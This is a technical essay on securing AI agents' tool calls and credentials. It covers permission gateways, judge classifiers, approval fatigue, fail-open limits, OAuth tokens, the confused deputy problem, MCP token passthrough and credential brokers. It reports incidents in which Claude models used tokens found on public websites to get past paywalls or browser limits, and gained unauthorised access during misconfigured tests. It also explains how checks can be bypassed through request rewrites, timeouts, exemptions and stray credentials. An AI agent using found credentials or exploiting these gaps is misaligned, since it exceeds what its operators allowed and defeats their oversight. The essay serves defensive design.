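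The request may also change between the check and the action. Claude Code lets users attach scripts, called hooks, that run when the program asks for permission and can rewrite the request. Until version 2.1.110, the program did not check the rewritten request against its deny rules. Silverlock's design avoids this by freezing the request before the decision.

Limits on the number of actions have a similar weakness. Suppose the gateway allows 20 deletions a day and has recorded 19. Five subagents each request one deletion at the same moment. If the gateway records a deletion only after it finishes, it reads a count of 19 for all five requests and allows them, and the day ends with 24 deletions. To prevent this, the gateway has to check the count and reserve the deletion in a single step, before the deletion runs.

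### Calls exempted as low-risk

Ge suggests that low-risk calls, such as reading a file, could skip the judge in production, and also suggests BART-MNLI as a quick filter for them. In these results, BART-MNLI missed more than 90% of the malicious calls, so using it would differ little from skipping the check.

Anthropic makes comparable exemptions in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model-based classifier replaces most approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier doesn't check file reads and searches, or edits to files inside the project folder. This avoids slowing down routine coding, and users can review the edits through version control.

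The difficulty with such exemptions is that the risk of a call can depend on earlier ones, as with the Slack message that is harmless unless the agent has read a confidential document. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a paper subtitled *Policies on Paths*, start from a similar case: a database read followed by an email outside the company. They define a policy as a function of four things:

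π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, and s* is its proposed next step. Σ is a record shared across the organisation's agents, for example of which ones have read restricted data. The result is the probability that the proposed step violates the policy. Ordinary access control uses only the agent and the type of action, so its decision is the same whatever the agent has read.

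One of the paper's example policies scores an external message by dividing the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has accessed by the scale's maximum. On an illustrative scale from 0 to 4, an email scores 0 at the start of a task and 0.75 after the agent has read a level-3 document. A cache that looks up decisions by agent and action alone would still return the earlier score of 0.

An exemption for reads can cause the same error without any cache. If reads skip the policy engine completely, nothing raises the sensitivity level, and the email scores 0 when the agent sends it. Reads can skip a slow judge, but the engine still has to record them. Recording takes little time because the engine doesn't have to search the whole path at every step. It can update a few stored values, such as the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps, and whether a person has given approval.

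*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* is a conceptual paper without experiments, and nobody has calibrated its probabilities against real violations. Its argument about sequences doesn't depend on those probabilities, because it also holds for a yes-or-no rule. The paper also describes a commercial implementation by Kyvvu, a company where two of its authors work. For speed, the implementation lets updates to the shared record reach different parts of the system at slightly different times. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore miss violations when many agents act at once.

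Claude Code handles part of the sequence problem by exempting the writing of a script but having a classifier evaluate the script's contents when the agent runs it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the results of those calls to protect the classifier from hostile text, so its input shows that the agent opened a document but not what the document contained.

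An action can also be wrongly labelled "low-risk" from the start. Some files in a project folder run without a separate command from the agent, so editing one can be enough to run code. The `.husky` folder, for example, holds scripts that run automatically during operations such as saving code to version control. In Claude Code 2.1.90, Anthropic added this folder to the directories that stay protected in the mode that otherwise accepts edits automatically. Version 2.1.98 fixed a fault that let the program approve a command as read-only even though the command could run arbitrary code.

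### Approvals that people stop reading

Many policies send risky calls to a person, who is slower than any automated judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

In a controlled test, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%.

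The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they had less at stake than real developers. Anthropic also published the results to support making auto mode the default. Neither point easily explains why refusals fell as the number of prompts grew. In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read when a question is substantial. But even an attentive reviewer judges only one proposed action, and Kaptein and colleagues point out that the steps leading to it may already include a violation.

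Users also write rules to avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. For 5% of users, the rule covered every shell command. Another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

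A standing approval this broad is like a cached decision that never expires and also applies to requests nobody has considered. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules because they would let commands skip the classifier. It keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic acknowledges its list of rules to ignore is bound to be incomplete.

### Limits, timeouts and late logs

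Software that analyses requests needs a limit on size or time, or a single very large request could stall it. The policy has to specify whether the enforcement point refuses requests above the limit (fail closed), lets them through (fail open) or asks a person. Asking is close to failing open if most people approve whatever appears. In 2026, a performance limit in Claude Code turned a configured block into a request for approval. Notebookcheck's *Claude Code leak* (2026) links this behaviour to a fix that Anthropic's release notes list for version 2.1.90.

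Timeouts present the same choice. In Ge's test, the slowest 1% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts took at least 2.9 seconds in Chinese and 3.7 seconds in English. A gateway that let calls through after two seconds without a verdict would skip the judge on more than 1% of them, or at least two in a typical task of 200 calls. The share would rise when the judge was busy. An agent stuck in a loop could overload the judge, so its own calls would go unchecked when checks were most needed.

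Kaptein and colleagues recommend blocking an agent's action by default when the policy check times out. They regard failing closed as the only acceptable default wherever regulation requires the guarantees the check provides. With this default, an outage of the policy engine stops every agent, so they also call for spare capacity and monitoring of the engine's health.

Claude Code has two optional settings that stop it from running when a safeguard is not in place. One, available since version 2.1.83, makes it exit if its sandbox cannot start, instead of running without one. The other, available since version 2.1.92, prevents it from starting until it has fetched the organisation's current rules. An administrator has to know about both settings and turn them on.

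Delaying log writes saves less time. Ge measured a median of 4.1 milliseconds to write a log entry and wait until it was safely on disk, against less than 0.01 milliseconds to leave it in memory to be written later. Over 200 calls, waiting adds about 0.8 seconds, compared with 160 seconds for the judge. If the machine crashes, an entry still in memory is lost, though the action it described may already have taken effect. It is safer to log the intended action first, run it only if that write succeeds, and then log the result.

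Failed writes also need to trigger an alert. Before version 2.1.108, Claude Code silently ignored failures to write its session transcript, for instance when the disk was full. A reviewer relying on the transcript, which is not a formal audit log, would have had no sign that entries were missing.

### Unfiltered access to stock exchanges

Stock markets had the same conflict between speed and control well before AI agents. In the United States, brokers have access to the exchanges, and each order carries a broker's identifier. Some brokers lent their identifiers to customers, whose orders then went to the exchange without passing through the broker's systems. Traders called this "unfiltered" or "naked" access if the orders reached the exchange without a risk check.

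Naked access was attractive because it gave customers, often high-frequency traders, "a fraction of a second advantage", according to *Statement at SEC Open Meeting* (Schapiro, 2010). Schapiro, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, cited an estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of daily trading volume in US shares.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a malfunctioning trading program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had suitable controls. Those brokers might not know what customers were trading under their identifiers, although they were legally responsible for all of it.

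The SEC (2010) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, with a compliance date of July 14, 2011. The rule requires brokers to run risk checks before an order enters the market, designed to stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes. With limited exceptions, the checks must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a broker can no longer rely on a customer's promise that checks are in place. The broker must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. Trading programs still ran out of control after the rule took effect, including one at Knight Capital in 2012.

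Some firms argued during the consultation that the exchanges should run the checks. The SEC accepted that an exchange's controls could help but left the primary responsibility with brokers. It granted a narrow exemption to brokers that forward orders from one exchange to another to meet rules on obtaining the best price. Another broker's controls have just checked those orders, so repeating every check would add cost without much benefit. Even these brokers must still screen for erroneous and duplicate orders.

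That is a better basis for an exemption than a general label such as "read-only". By the same reasoning, an agent's call could skip a check that another trusted component had just run on the same request. The SEC also applied its rule to all brokers, so none of them can attract customers with a faster, unchecked connection. A company can similarly set the checks for its agents centrally, so that individual teams don't weigh them against their own deadlines.

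### Gaining speed without skipping the check

Deny rules that are quick to check should run first, and on every call, including calls with a stored approval or an exemption. Kaptein and colleagues note that some rules, such as a requirement that the agent have a registered owner, depend only on the agent, so the engine can check them once before a task starts. Rules that depend only on the agent and the type of action can run before the engine looks at any history. In May 2026, Anthropic added rules to auto mode that block an action even when an exception would allow it.

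A cache is safer if each stored decision includes everything that could change the answer: the agent, the action and its arguments, the policy's version number, and the relevant facts about the path, such as the highest sensitivity level so far. When an administrator changes the policy, the version number also changes, so no old decision matches a new request. Kaptein and colleagues recommend versioning mainly so that auditors can reproduce past decisions, but it works equally well for this purpose. Revoking a permission should also delete the stored decisions that rely on it. If the deletion message is lost, having stored decisions expire after a few seconds limits the damage. For an irreversible action, a fresh lookup is usually worth the delay.

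The enforcement point should refuse any request that exceeds a size or time limit and tell the agent why. The agent can then split a large request into smaller ones, each of which gets a full check.

The slow judge can then handle only the actions that rules don't settle. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an early version of this sorting, which an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro built before auto mode existed. A small model automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. If rules could settle 90% of the 200 calls in the earlier illustration, the judge would check 20 and add 16 seconds instead of 160.

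Shortening the judge's answers can also reduce delay. Ge limited Qwen3.5-9B's answers to 10 tokens instead of 50, which cut its median delay on the Chinese samples from 1,981 to 303 milliseconds. The model blocked almost the same share of malicious calls (96.3% instead of 96.5%) and somewhat fewer legitimate ones. This saves more time than many exemptions would, and the model still judges every call.

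Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first answers with a single token and leans towards blocking. Actions it allows go ahead, and a second stage reasons through the ones it flags before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some actions that the first had rightly blocked. On 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. That is a small sample, but one would expect a second review of blocked actions to let more of them through.

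The main drawback of stricter checks is that they block legitimate work. At Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4%, about one of a task's 200 harmless calls would be blocked. At GPT-4o-mini's rates in Ge's test, between 6 and 25 would be blocked, and at Llama-3.1-8B's, about 75. Because real attacks are rare, most of these blocks are false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calls are malicious. GPT-4o-mini, at the better rates it achieved in Chinese, would block 93 of them and about 317 legitimate calls, so more than three-quarters of its blocks would be mistakes.

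In Claude Code's auto mode, a mistaken block typically leads to one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present. A judge with GPT-4o-mini's error rate in English would reach 20 mistaken blocks after roughly 160 harmless calls.

Staff who are interrupted too often may turn the check off. Anthropic reports that Gusto, one of its customers, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely. A judge that wrongly blocked one in eight calls would probably have the same effect.

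## Credentials that agents hold, inherit and find

A direct call works only if the resource accepts it. Suppose the agent in the running example has an open shell and a network connection to the customer database, but no password. The database rejects the login, so the agent can delete an account only through the gateway. If the agent then finds a working password in an old script, it can delete the account without the gateway.

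### What a bearer token proves

Many credentials that agents use are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes how programs use them on the web. OAuth lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The person approves the request, an authorization server issues a token, and the program sends the token with each call. Anyone who has a bearer token can use it just as any other holder can, without proving anything else, such as possession of a cryptographic key.

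A service that follows the standards carefully allows a call if four things are true (∧ means "and"):

allow = genuine(token) ∧ now < expiry(token) ∧ operation ∈ scope(token) ∧ audience(token) = this service

The audience is the service for which the authorization server issued the token. The formula doesn't mention the task or the program that sent the call. Suppose the agent's token lets it delete any account. The agent means to delete a test account, but it misreads a support ticket and sends a request to delete a customer's account. The two requests would differ only in the account number, so the service would allow either one unless it has a further rule of its own. It would also allow a thief's request. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the server.

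Some systems tie a token to a key that the holder must also have. This makes a copied token useless on another machine, but it doesn't restrict an agent that can use both the token and the key.

### How agents come to have tokens

Developers often supply secrets through environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes to every program it starts. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the current MCP specification, directs local tool servers that communicate over standard input and output to get their credentials this way. This keeps secrets out of the code, but if a developer sets the variable for the whole session instead of for one server, the agent's shell receives it too.

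Agents can also find credentials in files. Deployment scripts and settings files often contain tokens, and command-line programs save them to remember a login. An agent investigating a failed build has good reason to open such files. Once the agent reads a token, the token is in the model's context, and the model can put it into a later command. Logs may also contain tokens. Jones and Hardt discourage sending tokens in web addresses because servers are likely to log the addresses, and the MCP specification forbids the practice.

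An agent may be able to use a person's access without reading a secret. A coding agent usually runs under the account of the user who started it. If that user has logged in to a cloud provider's command-line program, the agent can run the program with the same rights. An agent that controls the user's browser can act on every site where the user is logged in. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends warning users that local MCP servers run with the same privileges as the program that launches them. It also notes that cloud machines often have an internal address from which software can fetch credentials, so an agent on such a machine may be able to request one even if the machine's files contain none.

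Service accounts belong to programs rather than people. A team that launches a second agent may reuse the first one's account to avoid another round of approvals. Agents can also share credentials by passing tokens to each other. If a parent agent that can delete accounts gives its token to a subagent that only needs to list them, the subagent can delete them too. The parent cannot take the token back, because the subagent has a copy. AgentKernel's rule that a subagent may have only a subset of its parent's permissions therefore works only if the subagent never receives the parent's token.

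A token also made the PocketOS deletion possible, as a later section explains.

### Four faults with different fixes

A token's scope may be wider than the task requires. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, clients (the programs that connect an agent to tool servers) should request only the scopes an operation needs. But if a server doesn't name those scopes, the client requests every scope the server lists. The rationale in the MCP guidance is that a general-purpose client rarely knows enough to choose, and that the authorization server and the user can narrow the request on the consent screen. Users may not do this reliably, given how rarely Claude Code users refuse a permission prompt. The guidance also includes a warning that people decline requests with too many scopes.

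Scope also tends to grow during a session. When a server refuses a call for lack of scope, the specification has the client request a new token covering both the old scopes and the missing ones:

S_new = S_previous ∪ S_required

This keeps the client from losing permissions it still needs. But an agent that reads files in its first task and edits one in its second starts its third with permission to edit, even if that task only involves reading. Unlike AgentKernel's permissions, which narrow by intersection, these widen by union until somebody starts again with a smaller token.

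Another problem is that a token can remain valid after the agent finishes its task. Jones and Hardt's sample token lasts 3,600 seconds, so if the agent deletes its test accounts in four minutes, the token still works for another 56. A client may also hold a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. The one-hour limit then restricts a thief who copied only the access token, but not an agent that holds both tokens. The Model Context Protocol recommends short-lived access tokens but does not require them.

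Even a narrow, short-lived token causes trouble if several agents share one identity. If three agents use an account that may delete 20 test accounts a day, one agent stuck in a loop can use up the allowance for all three. The database log lists only the shared account name, and an administrator can't suspend the faulty agent without suspending the other two.

The last fault, which Jones and Hardt call token redirect, occurs when a server accepts a token meant for another server. Suppose a company's calendar and mail services trust the same authorization server. If the mail service checks that a token is genuine and current but not its audience (the service it was issued for), an agent with a calendar token may be able to read mail. The MCP specification requires clients to name the intended server when they request a token, and servers to reject tokens that were not meant for them. This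 works only if the authorization server supports binding tokens to a particular server, but clients must name the intended server even if the authorization server does not.

Each fault can exist without the others. An agent can delete an entire database with a token that expires in five minutes if the token's scope allows it, and ten agents can share a token that covers only one calendar.

### A calendar agent with access to 4,000 mailboxes

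A company with 4,000 employees might use an agent to arrange meetings. To schedule a meeting of six people, the agent needs to know when they are free. The administrator gives it a service account that can read all 4,000 mailboxes, because the mail system stores calendars in mailboxes and one broad permission is quicker to set up than thousands of narrow ones. A room-booking program and the company's legal archive already use the same account.

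The task requires six calendars and no messages. The account gives the agent those six people's mail and the other 3,994 mailboxes as well. How much it could read before a token expires depends on scope, speed and time:

mailboxes exposed = min(mailboxes in scope, mailboxes read per second × seconds left)

At an assumed five mailboxes a second, the agent could go through all 4,000 in a little over 13 minutes, so a one-hour token exposes all of them. A five-minute token still exposes 1,500, which is a serious leak. A token limited to six calendars exposes only those calendars, however long it lasts. Token life still matters, because a credential that works for a year also gives access to mail that arrives during that year.

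Suppose a security analyst notices that someone read the finance director's mailbox at 14:02. The mail server's log gives the time, the mailbox and the name of the service account. It may give a network address, but that won't help if all three programs run on the same machine. The log cannot show which program read the mailbox, which employee had made a request, or whether the request concerned a meeting. The agent's own log might contain these details, but only if the call went through the tool that writes it. If the agent used the token from a shell, the analyst may have little evidence except the time.

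The analyst could revoke the credential at once, but that would stop the calendar agent for everyone, along with room booking and the legal archive. A gap in the archive might breach the company's record-keeping duties, so the analyst has a reason to leave the credential working while somebody investigates. The Model Context Protocol guidance lists this among the drawbacks of broad tokens, since revoking one disrupts every workflow that depends on it.

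| | Shared service account | Employee's own account | Credential for this meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | 4,000 mailboxes | The employee's mailbox and whatever colleagues share with that person | The times when six people are free |
| Identity in the mail server's log | The service account | The employee | The agent, the employee and the request |
| What revocation stops | The calendar agent for everyone, room booking and the legal archive | The agent's work for that employee, and perhaps the employee's own session | The booking of one meeting |

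The right-hand column applies only if the mail service can issue such a narrow credential and log all three facts. The next section covers brokers and short-lived tokens, which make this easier.

### The confused deputy

In the mailbox example, an employee could also get the agent to read something that the employee is not allowed to read. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an early case of this problem, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

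Tymshare's users ran a compiler that could write its debugging output to a file they named. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and kept them in a file in its own directory, so staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing file. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the file, destroying the billing information.

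The user had no permission to write to the billing file, and the compiler had permission but no reason to. Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence for the directory. It could not specify to the operating system which authority to use for which file.

Filtering file names wouldn't have solved this. The directory didn't have its name yet when the programmers wrote the code for debugging output, other files besides the billing file were sensitive, and some users had a legitimate reason to send output to that directory. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two, and other things besides files needed protection. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

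Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would hold another for the statistics file. The compiler would never have to look up a name under its own authority, so a user could not direct it to a file that the user had no right to change.

The calendar agent is in much the same position as the compiler. Suppose an employee asks it to add "whatever the director has written about the reorganisation" to an invitation. The employee can't open the director's mailbox, but the agent's service account can, and the mail server checks only that account's permissions. Someone outside the company could also give the instruction by putting it in the text of an invitation that the agent reads.

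A bearer token resembles a capability in that whoever holds it has the authority, but a typical token covers a whole class of objects, whereas a capability identifies a particular one. For email, the agent picks the mailbox separately by putting a name or number in its request, just as the compiler passed along a file name. A token that covers only one calendar is much closer to what Hardy had in mind.

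### Why MCP forbids token passthrough

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server often sits between an agent and another service. The agent's client sends the server a token with each request, and the server needs a token to call the other service. The easiest solution is to forward the one it just received. The MCP guidance calls this token passthrough when the server hasn't checked that the token was meant for it. The July 28, 2026 revision of the MCP specification forbids it: servers "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens" than those valid for their own resources. A server that calls another service must use a separate token issued by that service's authorization server.

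The guidance's most relevant reason here is that passthrough can let an agent bypass the MCP server. If the mail service accepts the client's token when the MCP server forwards it, the mail service will probably accept the same token straight from the client. An agent with that token and a network connection to the mail service can then skip the MCP server's request checks and rate limits. If the MCP server uses a separate token for the mail service, the agent's token doesn't work there.

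Passthrough also makes requests harder to trace. The MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart, and the mail service's log may show a source other than the server that sent the request. The MCP server and the mail service may also each rely on the other to validate the token, so that neither does. According to the guidance, a server that only forwards requests today may need controls later, and separate tokens make them easier to add.

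The ban doesn't remove the confused deputy problem, and in one respect it makes the server's job harder, because the MCP server now has its own authority over the mail service. If one upstream token covers every employee, the server must check which employee each request is for, or it will repeat the compiler's mistake. The guidance also describes a related danger with consent, which arises when a server uses one fixed identity with the other service for all its clients. If a user has already approved that identity, the other service may skip its consent screen when an unfamiliar client asks for access. The MCP server must therefore get the user's consent for each new client itself before it contacts the other service.

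Authorization is optional in MCP, and its authorization rules do not cover local servers that take credentials from the environment. Nextcloud MCP server's *ADR-005*, a design note, records that a remote server for the file-sharing software Nextcloud forwarded clients' tokens by default, in violation of the specification. It describes a token exchange as the alternative. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), MCP's development kits recently passed 400 million downloads a month. Unsafe defaults could therefore reach many organisations, though one project's admission does not show how many servers have them.

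### Tokens that Claude found on public websites

In October 2026, Anthropic described agents that used credentials nobody had given them for the task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour, including getting past a restriction to obtain data that required a token or a payment. The company withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

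One of the cases is the property map from the first section. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that Claude Mythos 5 was being tested on working out where someone had taken a photograph, and turned to a local government's map to narrow down the location. Its ability to click through web pages was limited, so it used the site's tokens to get the data directly. Search Engine Journal describes this data as available only for a fee, but Mint mentions no fee for the map. The obstacle may have been the model's limited control of the browser rather than a fee.

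The other case occurred while an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 internally. According to Search Engine Journal, the model found that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor a token, and used one to query the underlying database without paying. Later that month, Curi and Isenstadt (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*, identified the state as Georgia. Cybernews' *Claude randomly accessed voter data in US state Georgia* reports that the model obtained aggregate vote counts, which Georgia sells to the public, and no individual voter records, so "voter data" makes the incident sound worse than it was. The tokens came from an old version of the agency's website.

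Reports differ on the setting. A spokesperson's statement in CNA's *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count information behind paywall, Axios reports* refers to a training run, while Hindustan Times' *Claude’s unauthorised access to US voter data raises concerns* describes an internal statistics project, which better matches Search Engine Journal's account. The spokesperson also said that nobody had asked the model to request the token and that Anthropic has since taken measures to block such actions.

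A website that shows data in a visitor's browser often has to give the browser a way to fetch it. The Georgia token presumably existed so that the dashboard could draw its charts, but the server also accepted it for other queries. The fee evidently had no effect on direct queries. The agency could fix this by limiting the token to the queries that the dashboard makes. Anthropic's model could learn from the working token what the server would accept, but not what the agency had agreed to provide.

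*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the nearest figures for how often agents use credentials to get around controls. It reports that in Anthropic's offline monitoring, fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model) involved circumventing a restriction, and fewer than 0.01% involved a subagent gaining extra permissions. Neither category is limited to credentials, and both count only what the monitor detected. If a task takes 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% spread evenly would affect about 2% of tasks, so a large company could still see many incidents.

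Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four happened in the misconfigured cybersecurity tests from the first section, which ran without the usual safeguards. A first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The later search of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. Dividing four by 481 million doesn't give a rate of credential misuse, because most of those transcripts came from other kinds of work and the count leaves out milder cases such as the map and the dashboard.

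### When an agent acts with the user's authority

One answer to shared service accounts is to let each agent act as the employee it works for. This is simple because the company doesn't have to maintain a second set of permissions. If the employee can't open the director's mailbox, neither can the agent. The agent's access changes when the employee moves to another department and ends when the company closes the employee's account. Acting as the employee also prevents the confused deputy problem in the mailbox example, provided the agent has no authority of its own.

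In *Implementing End-User OAuth Identity Passthrough for Remote MCP Servers*, a post on the blog of the software vendor Truto, Gajavalli argues that the most important decision for a company opening its product to agents is how an agent inherits the user's identity. Gajavalli also warns against a shared service account "masquerading as personalization". Identity passthrough doesn't require token passthrough, because the MCP server can exchange the client's token for a separate one that still identifies the user.

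For the calendar agent, this would be a large improvement on access to 4,000 mailboxes. But the employee's authority covers everything they do at work, and the agent needs only a small part of it. An agent that arranges meetings could also send mail in the employee's name or delete years of correspondence. If the employee is a mail administrator, the agent may again be able to read all 4,000 mailboxes. Companies often give people broad access expecting them to use it slowly and with some judgement, but an agent may use it quickly and without judgement.

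Inherited authority doesn't protect against hostile text either. If an outsider's invitation leads the agent to forward a confidential message, the mail service receives a valid request on behalf of an employee who is allowed to forward it. The signatures in Kodathala's banking tests had the same limit.

The log has a similar weakness. It names the employee as the one who forwarded the message, whether the employee or the agent did it. This may be worse for the employee than an entry under a service account, which doesn't name a person.

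An agent that runs overnight needs a credential that still works after the employee has logged off, often a refresh token, and this brings back the problem of credentials that stay valid for too long. An agent in a group chat takes requests from people with different permissions. If it acts with the permissions of whoever set it up, everyone in the chat can use that person's access.

These problems are easier to manage if the agent has its own identity in addition to the user's, and the service allows only what both may do. A calendar agent working for a mail administrator could then read calendars but not messages, and the log would contain both names. The service has to check both identities for each request. If it can check only one, a component in front of it has to apply the narrower limit, and the agent must not have a credential that works without that check.

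## Keeping credentials out of the agent

An agent can delete test accounts from a database without holding the database password. A credential broker can keep the password and log in on the agent's behalf.

### A brokered request, step by step

Suppose the agent in the running example has to delete test account 4471.

1. The agent sends the broker a request that names either a stored secret (the customer-database credential) or a permitted operation (deleting a test account). The request contains no password.
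2. The broker identifies the agent and the task from something the model cannot write. This may be the operating system's record of which process opened the connection, or a session that the company's software started for a particular employee.
3. The broker compares the destination, the operation and its arguments with the policy, and refuses the request if no rule permits it.
4. The broker adds the secret and sends the request to the database.
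5. The database replies to the broker. The broker logs the action, removes any secret from the reply and passes the result to the agent.

The broker removes only one of the three conditions for a usable bypass path, the credential. The shell can still reach the database, and the database still has no rule about test accounts, so a single password left where the agent can find it reopens the path. A broker does not protect a database that requires no login.

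Some brokers work without changes to the agent's programs. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a sandbox that contains a meaningless placeholder in place of a program's key. The program sends the placeholder as it would send the key, and Anthropic's software replaces it with the real secret as the request leaves the sandbox. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar proxy that runs on the user's machine.

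GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) extends the idea to the agent's access to its own language model. By default, every process on a machine running GitHub's automated workflows can see the secrets in the machine's environment variables and configuration files. One proxy holds the model's token instead, and a separate gateway holds the credentials for MCP servers.

Three papers describe brokers that differ in how much they leave to the agent. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a proxy placed beside each agent. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a vault that attaches a secret only to requests for a declared destination. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that lets the agent request particular types of operation.

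| Design | What the agent sends | What the broker limits |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy (Maiti) | An ordinary request without a key | Destination, request rate and size |
| Vault (Kenney and colleagues) | A request and the name of a connector | Destination |
| Typed operations (Jin and colleagues) | A temporary handle for one type of operation, with arguments | Destination, operation, arguments, number of calls and time |

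### Keys scattered through a healthcare fleet

Maiti's agents show what a broker is meant to replace. A healthcare technology company was running nine of them in production on OpenClaw, the agent runtime that Kodathala also tested. An audit on March 11, 2026 produced four high-severity findings, all about credentials:

- One machine had 12 API keys in `.bashrc`, a settings file that the shell loads when it starts. They included a GitHub access token and credentials for Amazon's AI service, Bedrock.
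- Another machine's `.bashrc` contained a Bedrock key.
- On two machines, every process could read OpenClaw's main configuration file, which held the agent's stored credentials.

The company fixed all four the same day by removing the keys from `.bashrc` and tightening file permissions. On two machines, `.env` files, which hold program settings, were scattered through the agents' workspaces, and at least one contained tokens. Maiti lists these less severe findings as still open. Six of the nine machines had nothing worse than low-severity findings.

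In February, the company had introduced a hardened machine image that locked the credential directory and restricted access to `.env` files, but neither measure covers a key in `.bashrc`. The fix in March also saved backups of the `.bashrc` files, which presumably still contained the keys. Maiti doesn't mention replacing the keys, and deleting a key from the file doesn't remove copies that other processes may have made while they could read it.

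In the new design, the proxy runs in a sidecar container and holds the keys for Anthropic, GitHub, Google Cloud and the project tracker Linear. The agent sends its request to an address on its own machine, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request. A separate network policy limits which outside hosts each type of agent can reach.

Maiti writes that the proxy eliminates this class of exposure, but the paper contains no measurements taken with the proxy in place. The company was still migrating to it, and the latest machine image kept credentials in `.env` files. The audit is good evidence of the problem at one company, but the argument for the proxy is based only on its design.

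### A vault that checks the destination

Kenney and colleagues tested a working broker, Corvic Security Vault, which their employer sells. An administrator creates a connector for each outside service, which records the service's address, its secret and where the secret goes in a request. The agent's code receives only the connector's identifier.

The team ran two experiments in September 2026, one with a GitHub connector and one with a connector for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They wrote down the expected results of 16 checks in advance, and all 16 matched.

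Code that had no token made a successful authenticated request to GitHub. The team found no credentials in the sandbox's 20 environment variables and none of the 12 common credential files they looked for. Three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no token. OpenAI's API rejected a request because it carried no credential, so the vault had not attached the GitHub token to that request. The internal addresses from which cloud machines can fetch credentials did not respond.

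The FRED connector failed because the vault put the key in a request header, while FRED requires it in the web address. Nothing leaked, and the team scored leaks separately from whether a connector worked, so the failure does not count against the 16. But it shows that storing a secret centrally doesn't ensure that anyone has configured it correctly.

Sixteen checks on two connectors can't show how often credentials leak. The checks also did not cover redirects, OAuth token renewal, or an approved destination controlled by an attacker.

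### CapSeal: operations instead of secrets

An agent limited only by destination can still do anything the secret permits at an approved host. CapSeal narrows what the agent can do by using capabilities, which Hardy recommended for the confused deputy problem. The agent asks for one type of operation, and if the policy allows it, the broker returns a handle. The handle works only in that session, until it expires or reaches its call limit.

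For a web request, the capability can fix the method, host and path, and set a template for the contents. The broker checks the contents against the template before it uses the secret. If the template accepted only an account number, the agent in the running example could not add an instruction to also delete linked records.

For SSH, the usual way to run commands on a remote machine, the broker runs the command itself. It accepts only approved commands with a limited number of arguments, and checks that the remote machine has the expected cryptographic key. Jin and colleagues rejected SSH agent forwarding, a common alternative that lets software in the sandbox request signatures made with a key stored elsewhere. The key stays outside the sandbox, but software inside can use it to log in wherever the key works. Docker leaves forwarding on by default, although packages in its newest format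 must request it. Network rules still limit the destinations.

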